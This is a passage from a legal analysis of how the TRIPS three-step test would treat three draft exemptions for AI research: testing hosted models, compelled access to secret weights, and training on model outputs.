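The disagreement is partly about why only some versions of the test mention third parties. Geiger and colleagues regard their absence from the copyright versions as an omission that judges should correct. But the TRIPS negotiators included third parties in the patent version and left them out of Article 13, which could equally mean they wanted stricter limits on copyright exceptions.

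The cumulative reading fits the text better, since Article 13 states separate conditions and joins them with "and". The balanced reading is more convincing at the third step, where a judge can't decide what is "unreasonable" or "legitimate" without considering the reasons for the exception. The balanced reading is harder to justify at the second step, which forbids any conflict with normal exploitation. The declaration does not bind WTO panels, so a careful drafter would aim to satisfy each step separately and use the overall assessment as a fallback argument.

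### Three drafts under the test

Of the draft exemptions below, the first lets people test hosted models, the second makes developers give researchers access to secret weights, and the third lets people train models on outputs. The three-step test may not apply to any of them, but a drafter can prepare in case it does.

| Draft | Main danger | Wording that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Testing hosted models | It covers almost every customer | "To examine the model's behavior or security and report the findings, at the provider's usual price" |
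| Access to secret weights | It takes away a market for paid access, or exposes a secret | "For an approved project, on secure computers, under a duty of confidence and for reasonable payment" |
| Training on outputs | It lets rivals build substitutes | "Solely to study the original model or what training transfers, with no other use of the new model at any time" |

Testing a hosted model carries little risk under the three-step test, because Project A's team copies neither the weights nor the code. Even if the test applied, the team would pay for its queries like any other customer. The developer might lose some business over bad results, but a panel that followed the Canadian ruling would be unlikely to find that it had a legitimate interest in hiding a danger. The draft's weakness is its possible breadth. The music panel counted everyone who could use an exemption, not just those who did,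 so if any customer could call ordinary use "testing", the exemption might look as broad as the one for restaurants.

Compelled access to weights is most at risk of failing the test, because it affects secrets and code that treaties protect. If developers begin to sell supervised access to auditors, a law that gave Project B the same access for free could conflict with normal exploitation, even if the market was still small. That conflict would be enough to defeat the exemption under the cumulative reading, but a panel could weigh it against the public's interest in finding dangers under the balanced reading. Reasonable payment makes the conflict less likely under either reading. Confidentiality and secure computers also help to satisfy Article 39.

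If the model or its software is patented, the state can also rely on Article 31 of TRIPS, which allows use without the owner's permission, case by case and for adequate payment. The user must normally try to negotiate a license first, but a state may waive this for public noncommercial use. Article 31 would work better for a government evaluator than as a standing permission for every researcher.

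The third draft would probably fail the test if it let anyone train any model because, like Canada's stockpiling exception, it would let competitors prepare an unlimited supply of substitutes. The narrower wording is closer to the exception for regulatory testing, because researchers could make what they needed for the study but never sell it. The permission proposed earlier for filters that detect unsafe content goes slightly further. A developer that sells its own filters could object, so a cautious legislature might require payment for commercial filters.

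The draft should also state that the exemption limits only the developer's rights. Model outputs can reproduce other people's work, so without this statement a state might have to defend the exemption under Article 13 as a new exception to the copyright of film studios, authors or musicians.
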